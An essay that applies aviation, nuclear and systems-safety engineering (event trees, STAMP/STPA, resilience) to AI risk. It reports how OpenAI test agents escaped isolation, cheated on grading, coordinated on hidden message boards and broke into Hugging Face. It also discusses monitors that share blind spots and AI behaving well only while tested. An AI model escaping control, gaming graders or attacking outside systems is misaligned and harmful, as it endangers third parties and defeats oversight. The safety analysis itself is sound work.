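The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. Under guidance such as its *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), any failure that would be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", which by convention means no more than once in a billion flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this number comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each one is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

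Downer (2017) calculates in *The Aviation Paradox* that, to prove its reliability by testing, a single system would have to run for more than 114,000 years without failing, which is impossible. Engineers therefore test the parts to a lower standard and multiply their failure probabilities. If two identical parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100 million.

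This calculation assumes that failures are independent, and sometimes they aren't. A flock of birds can hit two engines at once, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. The FAA therefore also requires designers to assume that any single part could fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to show that the aircraft could still land safely.

### Reports, investigations and the accident record

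Airlines also learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics. If a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude, she can report it, and NASA removes her name before sharing the report. The FAA generally won't penalise an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. People can be frank with NASA partly because it can't take away their licences.

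After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which matters because the FAA may have approved the part that failed. Under international rules, these investigations are meant to prevent further accidents and don't assign blame.

Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025 and had 85 accidents, or 2.2 per million departures, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. In 2024 they had 95 accidents, or 2.6 per million. Most of these accidents killed nobody. The Flight Safety Foundation, using the same data, reports that the fatal accident rate fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. Deaths still rose from 296 to 387, because the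 crash of an Air India Boeing 787 killed 260 people.

One year's rate is weak evidence of a trend. The overall rate was 1.87 in 2023, lower than in either of the next two years, although ICAO (2025) adds that even the 2024 figures were better than those from before the pandemic. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counts accidents differently. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* gives IATA's figures for that year as 1.32 accidents per million flights, with eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths. IATA also complained that late investigations were holding back safety improvements, a serious problem because the industry improves by studying its failures.

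### Defence in depth and the event tree

A nuclear plant has several safeguards between its fuel and the public. Metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency pumps can cool the fuel, and the authorities can evacuate the area if everything else fails. This is *defence in depth*, the use of several independent safeguards so that no single failure causes an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes it as a way to address uncertainty, since an extra layer may stop an accident that nobody predicted. Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, also counts training, work rules and certification among the layers.

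Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how often all the layers would fail. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) define a plant's risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. Analysts often answer them with an *event tree*, which starts with a mishap and branches at each safeguard.

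Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses power from the electricity grid once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor core until the power returns, but the pump has a 10% chance of failing. In a million years of operation, the plant would lose grid power 50,000 times, with these results:

| Generators | Steam-driven pump | Result | Times in a million years |
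|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works (99.96%) | Not needed | Safe | 49,980 |
| Both fail (0.04%) | Works (90%) | Safe | 18 |
| Both fail (0.04%) | Fails (10%) | Core damage | 2 |

Analysts do this for every mishap they can think of and add up the frequencies of the branches that end in core damage. The total is the plant's *core damage frequency*.

If one power loss in 100 came with a flood that disabled both generators, the plant would lose both about 520 times in a million years, and the core would be damaged 52 times instead of twice. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami that followed flooded backup generators. Downer notes that the plant's safety assessments had misjudged the tsunami risk and wrongly treated the generators as independent.

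Experience has filled some of the gaps in these assessments. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, for example, analysts developed detailed fire models. But an event tree can include only the mishaps somebody has thought of, and Siu and colleagues acknowledge that analysts typically don't quantify "unknown unknowns".

### Nuclear targets and the nuclear record

The NRC's 1986 safety goals limit how much risk a nuclear plant may add for people nearby. The risk that a reactor accident will quickly kill one of them should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of such deaths from all other accidents, and a similar limit applies to cancer. These risks are hard to calculate, so regulators also use simpler targets. According to the NRC (1997), its staff proposed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, and a tenth of that for large, early releases of radioactive material.

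The plants' own assessments suggest they meet the first target. Siu and colleagues reviewed estimates for 61 American reactors, which ranged from about 4 to 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years and averaged 50. The world's accident record looks worse. By one count, there were six core-damage accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, or about 390 per million, nearly four times the target.

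Siu and colleagues object that this figure treats all reactors as interchangeable, though designs and sites differ and operators have made many improvements after accidents. Also, three of the six damaged cores were at Fukushima, where one tsunami hit them all. America's light-water reactors, the type its power plants use today, have had one such accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. With only one accident, the plausible rate runs from 10 to 800 per million reactor-years, a range too wide to show whether American plants meet the target.

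The objection is fair, but it also weakens the industry's case for safety. Downer points out that if an accident at one reactor is not evidence about the others, then years without an accident are not evidence about them either. The public may be safer than the core-damage figures suggest, because most of the radioactive material can stay inside the plant even when the core is damaged. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, finds a significant margin between the core-damage target and the NRC's health goals.

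### Are accidents normal?

The accident at Three Mile Island began with small faults. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. Other readings led them to believe there was too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

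The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee and are *tightly coupled*, which means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, however rare they are. He did not think every disaster was of this kind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recounts that he blamed the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on serious, avoidable failures of management.

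Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes their work on nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid. These *high-reliability organisations* are preoccupied with failure and reluctant to accept simple explanations. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can stop the landings if something on the deck looks wrong.

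Perrow thought an organisation had to choose between central control, which keeps everyone's actions consistent, and local freedom, which lets operators react quickly. High-reliability researchers think an organisation can have both if its staff share safety goals, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021).

This dispute is hard to settle by watching well-run organisations. At the worldwide rate of 390 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, researchers who watched 20 nuclear plants for ten years each would have about a 92% chance of seeing none. Perrow could attribute that result to luck and his opponents to good management. His claim is also hard to refute because he can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet.

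*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* combines the two theories by considering how organisations change over time. Good habits keep an organisation reliable for a while, but people gradually depart from safe practice, and eventually an unlikely event turns this decline into an accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) finds common causes of this kind behind Three Mile Island, the Challenger disaster and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It argues that AI developers face the same pressures, and that an organisation can complete every safety procedure and still cause a catastrophe. The engineer Nancy Leveson wants to move beyond both theories by treating safety as a matter of control across the whole system.

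### How airliners became reliable

Airliners are as safe as their makers predict, which is surprising if tests can't establish that a part will last a billion hours. In *The Aviation Paradox*, John Downer, who studies technology at the University of Bristol, explains that regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed and check that the new one is similar enough to perform as well. He thinks the official account, in which engineers derive reliability from tests and calculations, is misleading.

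This method depends on a long record of service, designs that change slowly, and thorough study of failures. In 1953 and 1954, two De Havilland Comets, among the first jet airliners, broke up in the air. Investigators found that stress had cracked the metal at the corners of the square windows, a weakness that earlier pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. The lesson remained useful because later aircraft were still pressurised metal tubes with windows. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and new composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades.

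Concorde's designers broke with this tradition. The plane flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed new wings, landing gear and heat-resistant alloys. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years. One crashed in 2000, which by Downer's estimate made Concorde about ten times less reliable than conventional airliners. One crash is weak evidence for an exact rate, but it is enough to show that Concorde's safety was never established the way conventional airliners' safety was.

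Reactors lack aviation's long operating record. There were only about 400 before the Fukushima accident. Their designs varied, and builders adapt even similar reactors to local conditions. Downer calculates that if all 400 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would still be only about a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Nuclear regulators therefore have to depend on tests and models, which aviation regulators only claim to do.

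In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) concludes that the success of airliners should make people more doubtful of claims that other technologies almost never fail. Some disasters result from beliefs that were reasonable given every available test, so better management could not have prevented them. Unlike the accidents in Perrow's theory, which come from complex interactions, these can result from a single part that engineers have misunderstood.

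### Does AI meet the same conditions?

Several AI researchers defend the comparison with these industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to advanced AI among the industries it examines, because of the possible scale of a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends borrowing audits, redundant safeguards and safety margins. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that alignment researchers adopt the habits of high-reliability organisations, and Dietterich thinks people and AI systems doing high-risk work together must function as such an organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, doesn't think AI developers can learn safety the way these industries did, because he expects nobody would survive the most important failure.

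AI developers could learn about common faults much faster than airlines did. A model that performs 10 million tasks a day completes a billion in 100 days. If it deletes the wrong file, its developers can often rerun the task thousands of times with small changes, whereas crash investigators can't rerun a flight. But developers would learn little from a billion ordinary tasks about how an agent would behave with access to a power grid.

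People outside the company also have to learn about failures. Self-driving cars already have something like aviation's system. The NTSB has investigated several crashes, including one in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona (Macrae, 2021). But when an AI agent misuses a customer's account, often only the company that built it has the records needed to find out why. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work on adapting nuclear and aviation incident reporting, including reports of near-misses, to AI. Incident reporting is probably the easiest practice to borrow, because it doesn't require anyone to know how safe a model is.

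AI differs most from aviation in how often its designs change. Developers can replace a model within months, and a good record for one version can give people false confidence in the next, as the regression in GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Although most language models share a basic architecture, as airliners share a basic shape, much of a model's behaviour comes from its training, which changes with each version. A hospital that used the same model for the same task for ten years could build up a useful record, but it would have to do without newer models.

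Frequent changes would matter less if developers understood what caused each failure. Once investigators traced the Comet crashes to cracks in the metal, other manufacturers knew what to avoid. AI developers can often make a failure rarer without knowing what caused it, so a fix may work on the tested cases and fail on others.

AI is also subject to weaker outside control. The FAA can refuse to approve an airliner that its manufacturer wants to sell, but OpenAI set the standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, ran the tests and made the decision. An independent regulator would help, though it would not be enough. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. Downer, in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, takes this as a sign that Boeing's culture had declined. Rules can require extra checks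 for a new design, but somebody still has to judge what counts as new, and a company under commercial pressure may judge badly. Aircraft manufacturers at least know that a reputation for crashes can ruin their sales, whereas an AI company may lose much less if its model harms people who aren't its customers.

The biggest difference is that an AI system may act against its own safeguards. If it could tell that it was being tested, it might behave better than usual, which a cracked window can't do. Persistence like GPT-6.1 Astra's may be enough to get past a safeguard, even without hostility. Nuclear risk assessments offer little guidance here because the published estimates typically leave out sabotage and other security-related scenarios.

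Suppose three AI monitors watch an agent, and each misses one harmful action in 100. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one in a million. If the monitors are copies of one model and share every blind spot, all three will miss the same one in 100. An agent that keeps trying different approaches could find a blind spot and use it repeatedly. Shen and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when one software agent approved another's method for spreading misinformation. Defence in depth can still work if the safeguards fail for different reasons. For example, a developer could combine an AI monitor with a simple program that blocks unapproved deletions, since an argument that fools the monitor would have no effect on the program.

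## How does systems-theoretic safety engineering apply to AI?

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB found that both drivers had made mistakes, that Tesla hadn't designed the car's automation to recognise a crossing truck, and that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. The crash didn't depend on any part breaking, and the automation worked as designed. An event tree would have been a poor way to analyse it, because analysts use event trees to look for safeguards that fail.

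Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, uses this crash to explain the ideas of Nancy Leveson. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), attributes accidents to inadequate control and feedback across people, organisations and machines. A *controller* can be a person, a team, a regulator or a computer program. It influences some process through *control actions* and receives *feedback* about the results. To keep the process safe, it needs four things:

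- Goal: it has objectives, and limits that it must enforce.
- Action: it can change what the process does.
- Observation: it can find out what state the process is in.
- Model: it has an accurate enough picture of how the process works.

Leveson finds that accidents often occur when a controller misunderstands the process it controls. Joshua Brown, who died in 2016 when his Tesla hit a truck while on Autopilot, could see the road and reach the brake, but he may have believed that the car would detect the truck. Tesla was also a controller, since it decided how much inattention Autopilot would allow. Blaming only Brown would have left other drivers with the same system.

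According to Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) in *Unsafe at any AUC*, STAMP doesn't use the nuclear analysts' method of multiplying failure probabilities, because Leveson thinks nobody can know those probabilities for complex systems. Perrow would object that extra controls make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. Leveson answers, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that engineers should derive each control from an explicit model of the whole system. Better still, they should redesign the system so that the hazard can't arise, which can make it simpler as well as safer.

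### The four steps of STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is the method for finding hazards that Leveson built on STAMP. Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses, and a release manager has to decide whether it is ready. (The company and everything about it are invented.)

**1. Losses and hazards.** The analysts start with the loss they want to prevent, which here is customers losing money. One hazard that could lead to this loss is the agent sending a payment the customer hasn't approved. Some unapproved payments would go to genuine suppliers and do no harm, but the analysts assume the worst conditions, such as an invoice arriving from a fraudster. They can't stop fraudsters from trying, so they concentrate on the agent. Reversing the hazard gives them a safety constraint: the agent must not send a payment without the customer's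 approval.

**2. Control structure.** Next, the analysts draw a diagram of everyone and everything that influences the agent. The chief executive sets the launch date. The release manager approves or withdraws the model, engineers train it, and testers report to the release manager. Customers approve payments and complain to customer service. Arrows show who controls whom and who receives feedback. The analysts may already notice that no arrow leads from customer service to the release manager.

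**3. Unsafe control actions.** The analysts then ask how each control action could create a hazard. STPA gives them four possibilities to check:

| How the action could be unsafe | Releasing the model | Withdrawing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The manager holds back a corrected version while customers go on using the faulty one. | The manager leaves the model in use after it has paid a fraudster. |
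| Taking it causes a hazard | The manager releases a model that skips approvals on long tasks. | An older model that never asks for approval takes over. |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The manager releases the model before the testers have finished. | The manager acts a week after the first complaint. |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The manager ends a limited trial before the rush at the end of the month. | The manager brings the model back before anyone has found the fault. |

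**4. Loss scenarios.** Finally, they ask why a sensible manager might do any of these things. She might release the model early because her screen shows a green mark beside "long tasks", though the mark means only that testing has begun. The light that misled the operators at Three Mile Island had a similar flaw. Or the testers might know about the fault but have no authority to delay the launch.

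In another scenario, everyone does their job. The testers approve Monday's version, the engineers make the model more persistent on Tuesday, and the manager releases the changed model on Wednesday with a complete set of test results from before the change.

The company could prevent this by requiring results for the exact version it releases. It could also remove the original hazard by having the bank demand a code that only the customer knows. The analysts would then need to repeat the steps, because a customer who enters 60 codes a day may stop reading the invoices.

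### What analysts have found in AI systems

Dobbe applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. One of his examples is predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crimes will happen. Developers can adjust the model until its forecasts pass a fairness test. But if officers still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and developers train the next model on those arrests, the bias returns. Someone who examined only the model would miss this, because the problem also depends on what the police do.

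He also discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using an automated risk classification. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that designers should have modelled what a false accusation would do to a family, which would have led them to provide proper ways to contest one. That is plausible, but missing controls are much easier to spot after a scandal, and his chapter doesn't test whether STPA would have found them beforehand. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses the same tradition to respond to the *International AI Safety Report*, and welcomes that report's mention of system safety.

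Leveson traces nearly all the serious software accidents of the two decades before 2012 to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. This is a problem for general-purpose AI because Dobbe considers large language models so flexible that people struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them, whereas it is fairly easy to say what an invoice agent must never do. STPA can't remove this difficulty, since its first step is to decide what the system must not do.

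*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied all four steps to a published *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. In the safety case's scenario, an AI company lets an agent work on secret research code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. AI monitors and a human auditor check the agent's work, and a team of developers can shut it down. Mylius listed 18 hazards and analyzed one, the agent sending secret data outside the company.

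His analysis revealed several weaknesses that the safety case had not addressed. For example, managers might delay a shutdown because the research was urgent, and security staff might lack the authority to overrule them. The agent might also persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work. Testing only the monitors would miss these problems.

This is a useful demonstration, but the comparison favours STPA because the safety case was a sketch that wasn't meant to be exhaustive. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these weaknesses. He didn't try the method on a working system, but he recommends that AI companies assign one or two people to a pilot study. He cites a similar pilot at Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time looking for causes of service failures. Google reports that they found defects, and that knowing about them earlier would probably have prevented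 at least four major incidents. That is better evidence for STPA, although it concerns ordinary software, which doesn't try to evade its controls.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives a reusable list of ways people could lose control of an AI system. It covers the simplest arrangement, in which humans control a process that contains an AI. In one scenario, the operators know they should switch the AI off but depend on it too much to do so. In another, a government relaxes its rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. The AI might also behave well only until its developers finish testing it.

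An AI that understands its designers' aims better than its operator does might refuse an order because obeying would be dangerous. Under Barrett and colleagues' definition, this is a loss of control, even though the AI is arguably well aligned. A company that wants both alignment and obedience would have to decide in advance what the AI should do in such cases.

Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They found the list easy to use, and many of its entries applied. But they did not compare it with other methods, and they left out systems with several AI agents. A better test of STPA would be to give the same unreleased system to two teams, one using STPA and the other holding an ordinary workshop, and later compare the teams' lists with the faults that appeared. None of these three works includes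 such a test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It relied on isolation to keep them off the internet and, in most tests, apart from one another.

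The agents got around both restrictions and began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, the Washington Examiner reports in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

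The agents were trying to do well on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the expected answer by cheating. They believed the grading program also checked how they had found it, so many kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the extra effort didn't improve their scores.

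OpenAI's technical report shows that people in the company had seen parts of the problem much earlier:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking tests and the message board, and those on call advised that the tests did not have to stop.
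- **July 5:** After the shared service stopped working, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down the same day and made repairs. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or how significant it was.
- **July 7 and 8:** OpenAI resumed the tests, and within a day the agents had set up a new message board.
- **July 11 to 13:** The agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day.

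The table below arranges OpenAI's account in STAMP's terms. It is an illustration of the method.

| Controller | What it was supposed to prevent | Problem with feedback or understanding | What OpenAI says it is changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Models learning to cheat | They found only afterwards that attempts to get around limits had increased during training. | More monitoring of models' reasoning and stricter alignment requirements |
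| The isolated test environment | Agents reaching the internet or each other | A service that many tests shared gave agents a way to do both. | Stronger isolation and less internet access |
| Staff on call | Dangerous tests continuing | They knew about the message board in June but did not consider it a reason to stop. | Better alerts and a stronger response process |
| Leaders of the July response | The same thing happening again | They lacked the full picture that other staff had seen in parts. | A central response process |

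OpenAI also locked away the research model that caused most of the trouble and delayed some training.

The staff on call in June already had the feedback they needed, so another alarm would not have helped much. They probably lacked an accurate picture of what agents could do once the agents could share discoveries. This fits Leveson's view that accidents often begin with a mistaken model in the controller's mind. A year earlier, Mylius had listed a delayed shutdown as an unsafe control action. The causes he suggested included commercial pressure, weak authority, and a team's mistaken belief that it could safely let the agent continue under closer monitoring. The decision in June looks most like the last of these.

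OpenAI also reported that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the agents' activity as unsafe. The company therefore had a suitable control but wasn't using it on a model that had few other restraints. With STPA, someone might have asked whether a test run without those safeguards needed stronger ones around it.

Since then, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. METR wants investigators to find out, for example, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether agents deceived people. These are good questions, but Dobbe warns that a search for root causes can become too narrow. Leveson's investigation method, CAST, starts from the same kind of diagram as STPA. Investigators using it would also ask why the people in charge in July didn't know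 what one team had seen in May.

### Preparing for surprises

STPA works best on hazards that somebody can foresee. *Resilience engineering* is the study of how organisations anticipate, absorb and recover from surprises. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found the field in the 2000s. Hollnagel says resilient organisations must be able to respond to events, monitor for trouble, learn from experience and anticipate what may come. He also thinks researchers should study ordinary days, because workers keep a system safe by making small adjustments that no procedure describes. Woods studies how people cope when events exceed their plans, as when a hospital runs out of beds after a bus crash and staff turn the cafeteria into a ward.

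By Hollnagel's standards, OpenAI responded quickly on July 5 but had not learned enough from what its staff saw in May and June. It repaired the weaknesses that the responders had found, and the agents then found others.

Kroll and colleagues describe several ways to practise for surprises. In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its project has already failed and suggests reasons, which makes it easier for people to voice doubts. In *chaos engineering*, staff deliberately cause faults in a running service to see whether they can recover. An AI company could similarly rehearse an escape by AI agents, with one team playing the agents and another trying to notice and stop them.

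The engineers who keep large websites running also use an *error budget*. If a service promises to work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used those minutes, the team delays new features. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but they must justify doing so in a later review. Kroll and colleagues think the budget works because leaders commit to it before they face pressure to launch something. An AI company could use one for small faults, such as an agent asking for permission too often. It would be a poor way to handle break-ins at other companies, since nobody should plan for an acceptable number of those.

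In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika apply safety engineering to existential risks (x-risks), which could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. They divide the risk from a hazard into the hazard itself, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to it. If a step is icy, for example, salt reduces the hazard, using the back door reduces exposure, and strong bones reduce vulnerability. In AI, they associate alignment with reducing hazards, monitoring with reducing exposure, and robustness with reducing vulnerability.

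They also ask researchers to check whether safety work will make AI more capable in general. For instance, a method that helps an agent follow long instructions might prevent mistakes but could also make the agent better at hacking. This question is valuable when choosing a research project. Dividing risk into parts, such as hazard and exposure, is less reliable when an AI can change several of them at once. In July, the hazard was the agents' tendency to cheat, which also increased Hugging Face's exposure because it led the agents to look for a way out.

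### When a system passes the analysis

Kroll and colleagues consider STAMP promising for AI, but they worry that people will assume a system is safe because it passed the analysis. An analysis is valid only for the system as the analysts described it. A more detailed description looks more convincing and makes it easier to forget what was left out.

The July incident shows how this could happen. An analyst who diagrammed OpenAI's test environment in April might reasonably have shown the shared service as a software supplier, with no arrows between agents. Every control on that diagram could have passed inspection. Mylius's example has a different gap. His hazards include agents setting up unauthorised communication channels, which is close to what happened, but all six of his losses fall on the AI company. Harm to an outsider like Hugging Face would count only as damage to the company's reputation,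 finances or legal position. Mylius says a full analysis could include other people's losses, and the incident suggests that it should.

Some of the gaps arise because a language model learns much of its behaviour from examples, whereas engineers write down what most software is supposed to do. An analyst can draw a box for the agent in a diagram without being able to list everything it might do. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STPA has to change to deal with this.

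Even a good STPA report is of little use if a company's leaders ignore it. Kroll and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests, asking what use one is if leaders routinely release products that fail it. They want people inside a company to be protected when they raise concerns and to have the power to affect its decisions, with regulation where the company's interests conflict with safety. In the invoice example, this might mean that the head of testing can stop a launch and that the chief executive can't dismiss her for it.

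They say people can reduce AI risk but never "solve" it, and they agree with the management view that safety needs continual effort. But they distrust forms of risk management that begin by choosing an acceptable level of harm. They want engineers to define losses with the public's help and then aim to eliminate them.

Their argument is weaker where it treats alignment as the performance of one component and dismisses talk of human extinction as a distraction from present harms. They are right that a well-aligned model wouldn't make a whole system safe, but in July the model's own tendencies helped defeat the controls around it. A component that looks for ways past the others affects every other part of the system, so analysts using STPA need alignment research to describe that component accurately.

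Barrett and colleagues don't know whether their approach would work for an AI far more intelligent than the people controlling it. They suggest that if no effective control structure is possible, trying to draw one might show designers that they shouldn't build the system. This would depend on the designers judging the AI's abilities correctly. If they underestimated the AI, every control in their diagram could look strong enough.

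## Can alignment be managed if the worst failure cannot be undone?

OpenAI underestimated its agents in July 2026, but it was able to correct the mistake. The most serious objection to managing alignment is that a company could one day make the same kind of mistake with an AI system able to kill everyone, and then nobody would be left to correct it. The argument has four steps:

1. People manage a risk by learning from failures.
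2. At some level of capability, a misaligned AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and nobody could learn from that failure.
3. People can run tests only where they would survive a failure, and conditions there differ from conditions at the dangerous level.
4. People therefore have to succeed at the dangerous level the first time, using methods they have never tested there.

An attempt whose failure humanity couldn't recover from is a *critical try*.

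The first step is a little too narrow, because good managers also look for hazards before anything fails, as analysts do with STPA. But such precautions depend on experience. Downer explained that aviation regulators trust a new aircraft design largely because it resembles old ones, so the objection still applies if a very capable AI would be unlike anything people had tested.

### How the argument developed

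Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, applied this reasoning to all threats that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People learned to cope with wild animals, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these disasters happened many times and left survivors, but nobody can learn about extinction that way. Bostrom concluded that ordinary risk management would be ineffective against these threats and that people would have to act before the first existential disaster.

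Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same argument about alignment in a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on the first critical try, and that researchers with unlimited retries would find working methods within a hundred years. He would have settled for an AI that carried out some enormously useful task, as long as the chance of it killing a billion people was below 50%.

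The list also explains why tests on weaker systems might not be enough. Some problems, such as an AI behaving well only until it can safely stop, may appear only in very capable systems. Researchers could try to produce these problems early, in a laboratory. But they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in a weak system, and find remedies that still worked in a strong one.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier (2025), in *More Was Possible*, quotes their version: "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Yudkowsky thought many AI safety researchers still misunderstood the point, and *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence)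 tries to explain it through historical examples.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Nobody could go there to fix it, but its designers had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any to correct the mistake.

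Yudkowsky uses the Viking case to argue that people cannot always fix things later. The radio link let engineers correct many faults, but not a fault in the link itself. AI developers rely on monitoring, retraining and the ability to shut a system down, and if a misaligned AI disabled these, they would likewise be unable to correct it. The AI might even do so deliberately, whereas Viking's failure was an accident.

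NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded. NASA had experience with earlier probes, could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, and understood the physics very well. But its tests on Earth had not reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity. Yudkowsky argues that people can learn a great deal from similar systems and still not learn enough. He adds that AI developers understand their models far less well than NASA understood its probe.

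His third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building around 1929 to stop a sudden German attack. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an invading army to take at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it. That would have given them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell.

Yudkowsky uses the French defeat to answer people who say developers will get many tries because they will build many AIs. France could lose a soldier or a skirmish and fight on, but it couldn't go back to 1929 and put the forts somewhere else. Similarly, the founder of a shoe company can redesign the shoe several times but usually gets only one chance to make the company succeed before the money runs out.

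These cases show that a project can fail despite a repair channel, careful tests and long experience, but not how often that happens, since Yudkowsky chose three failures. One reader replied that Germany also had only one chance at its plan, and the plan worked. Another reader, a former aerospace engineer, gave rough figures for cubesats, the very small satellites that universities often build. Up to about 2009, around half of them never made contact after launch or failed within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20%, partly because builders could buy parts that had already flown. That rate is still high, but the drop suggests that experience with one satellite can help with the next.

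### How much can people learn beforehand?

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but believes they can learn something about it from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses having to succeed on that try with being unable to learn anything beforehand.

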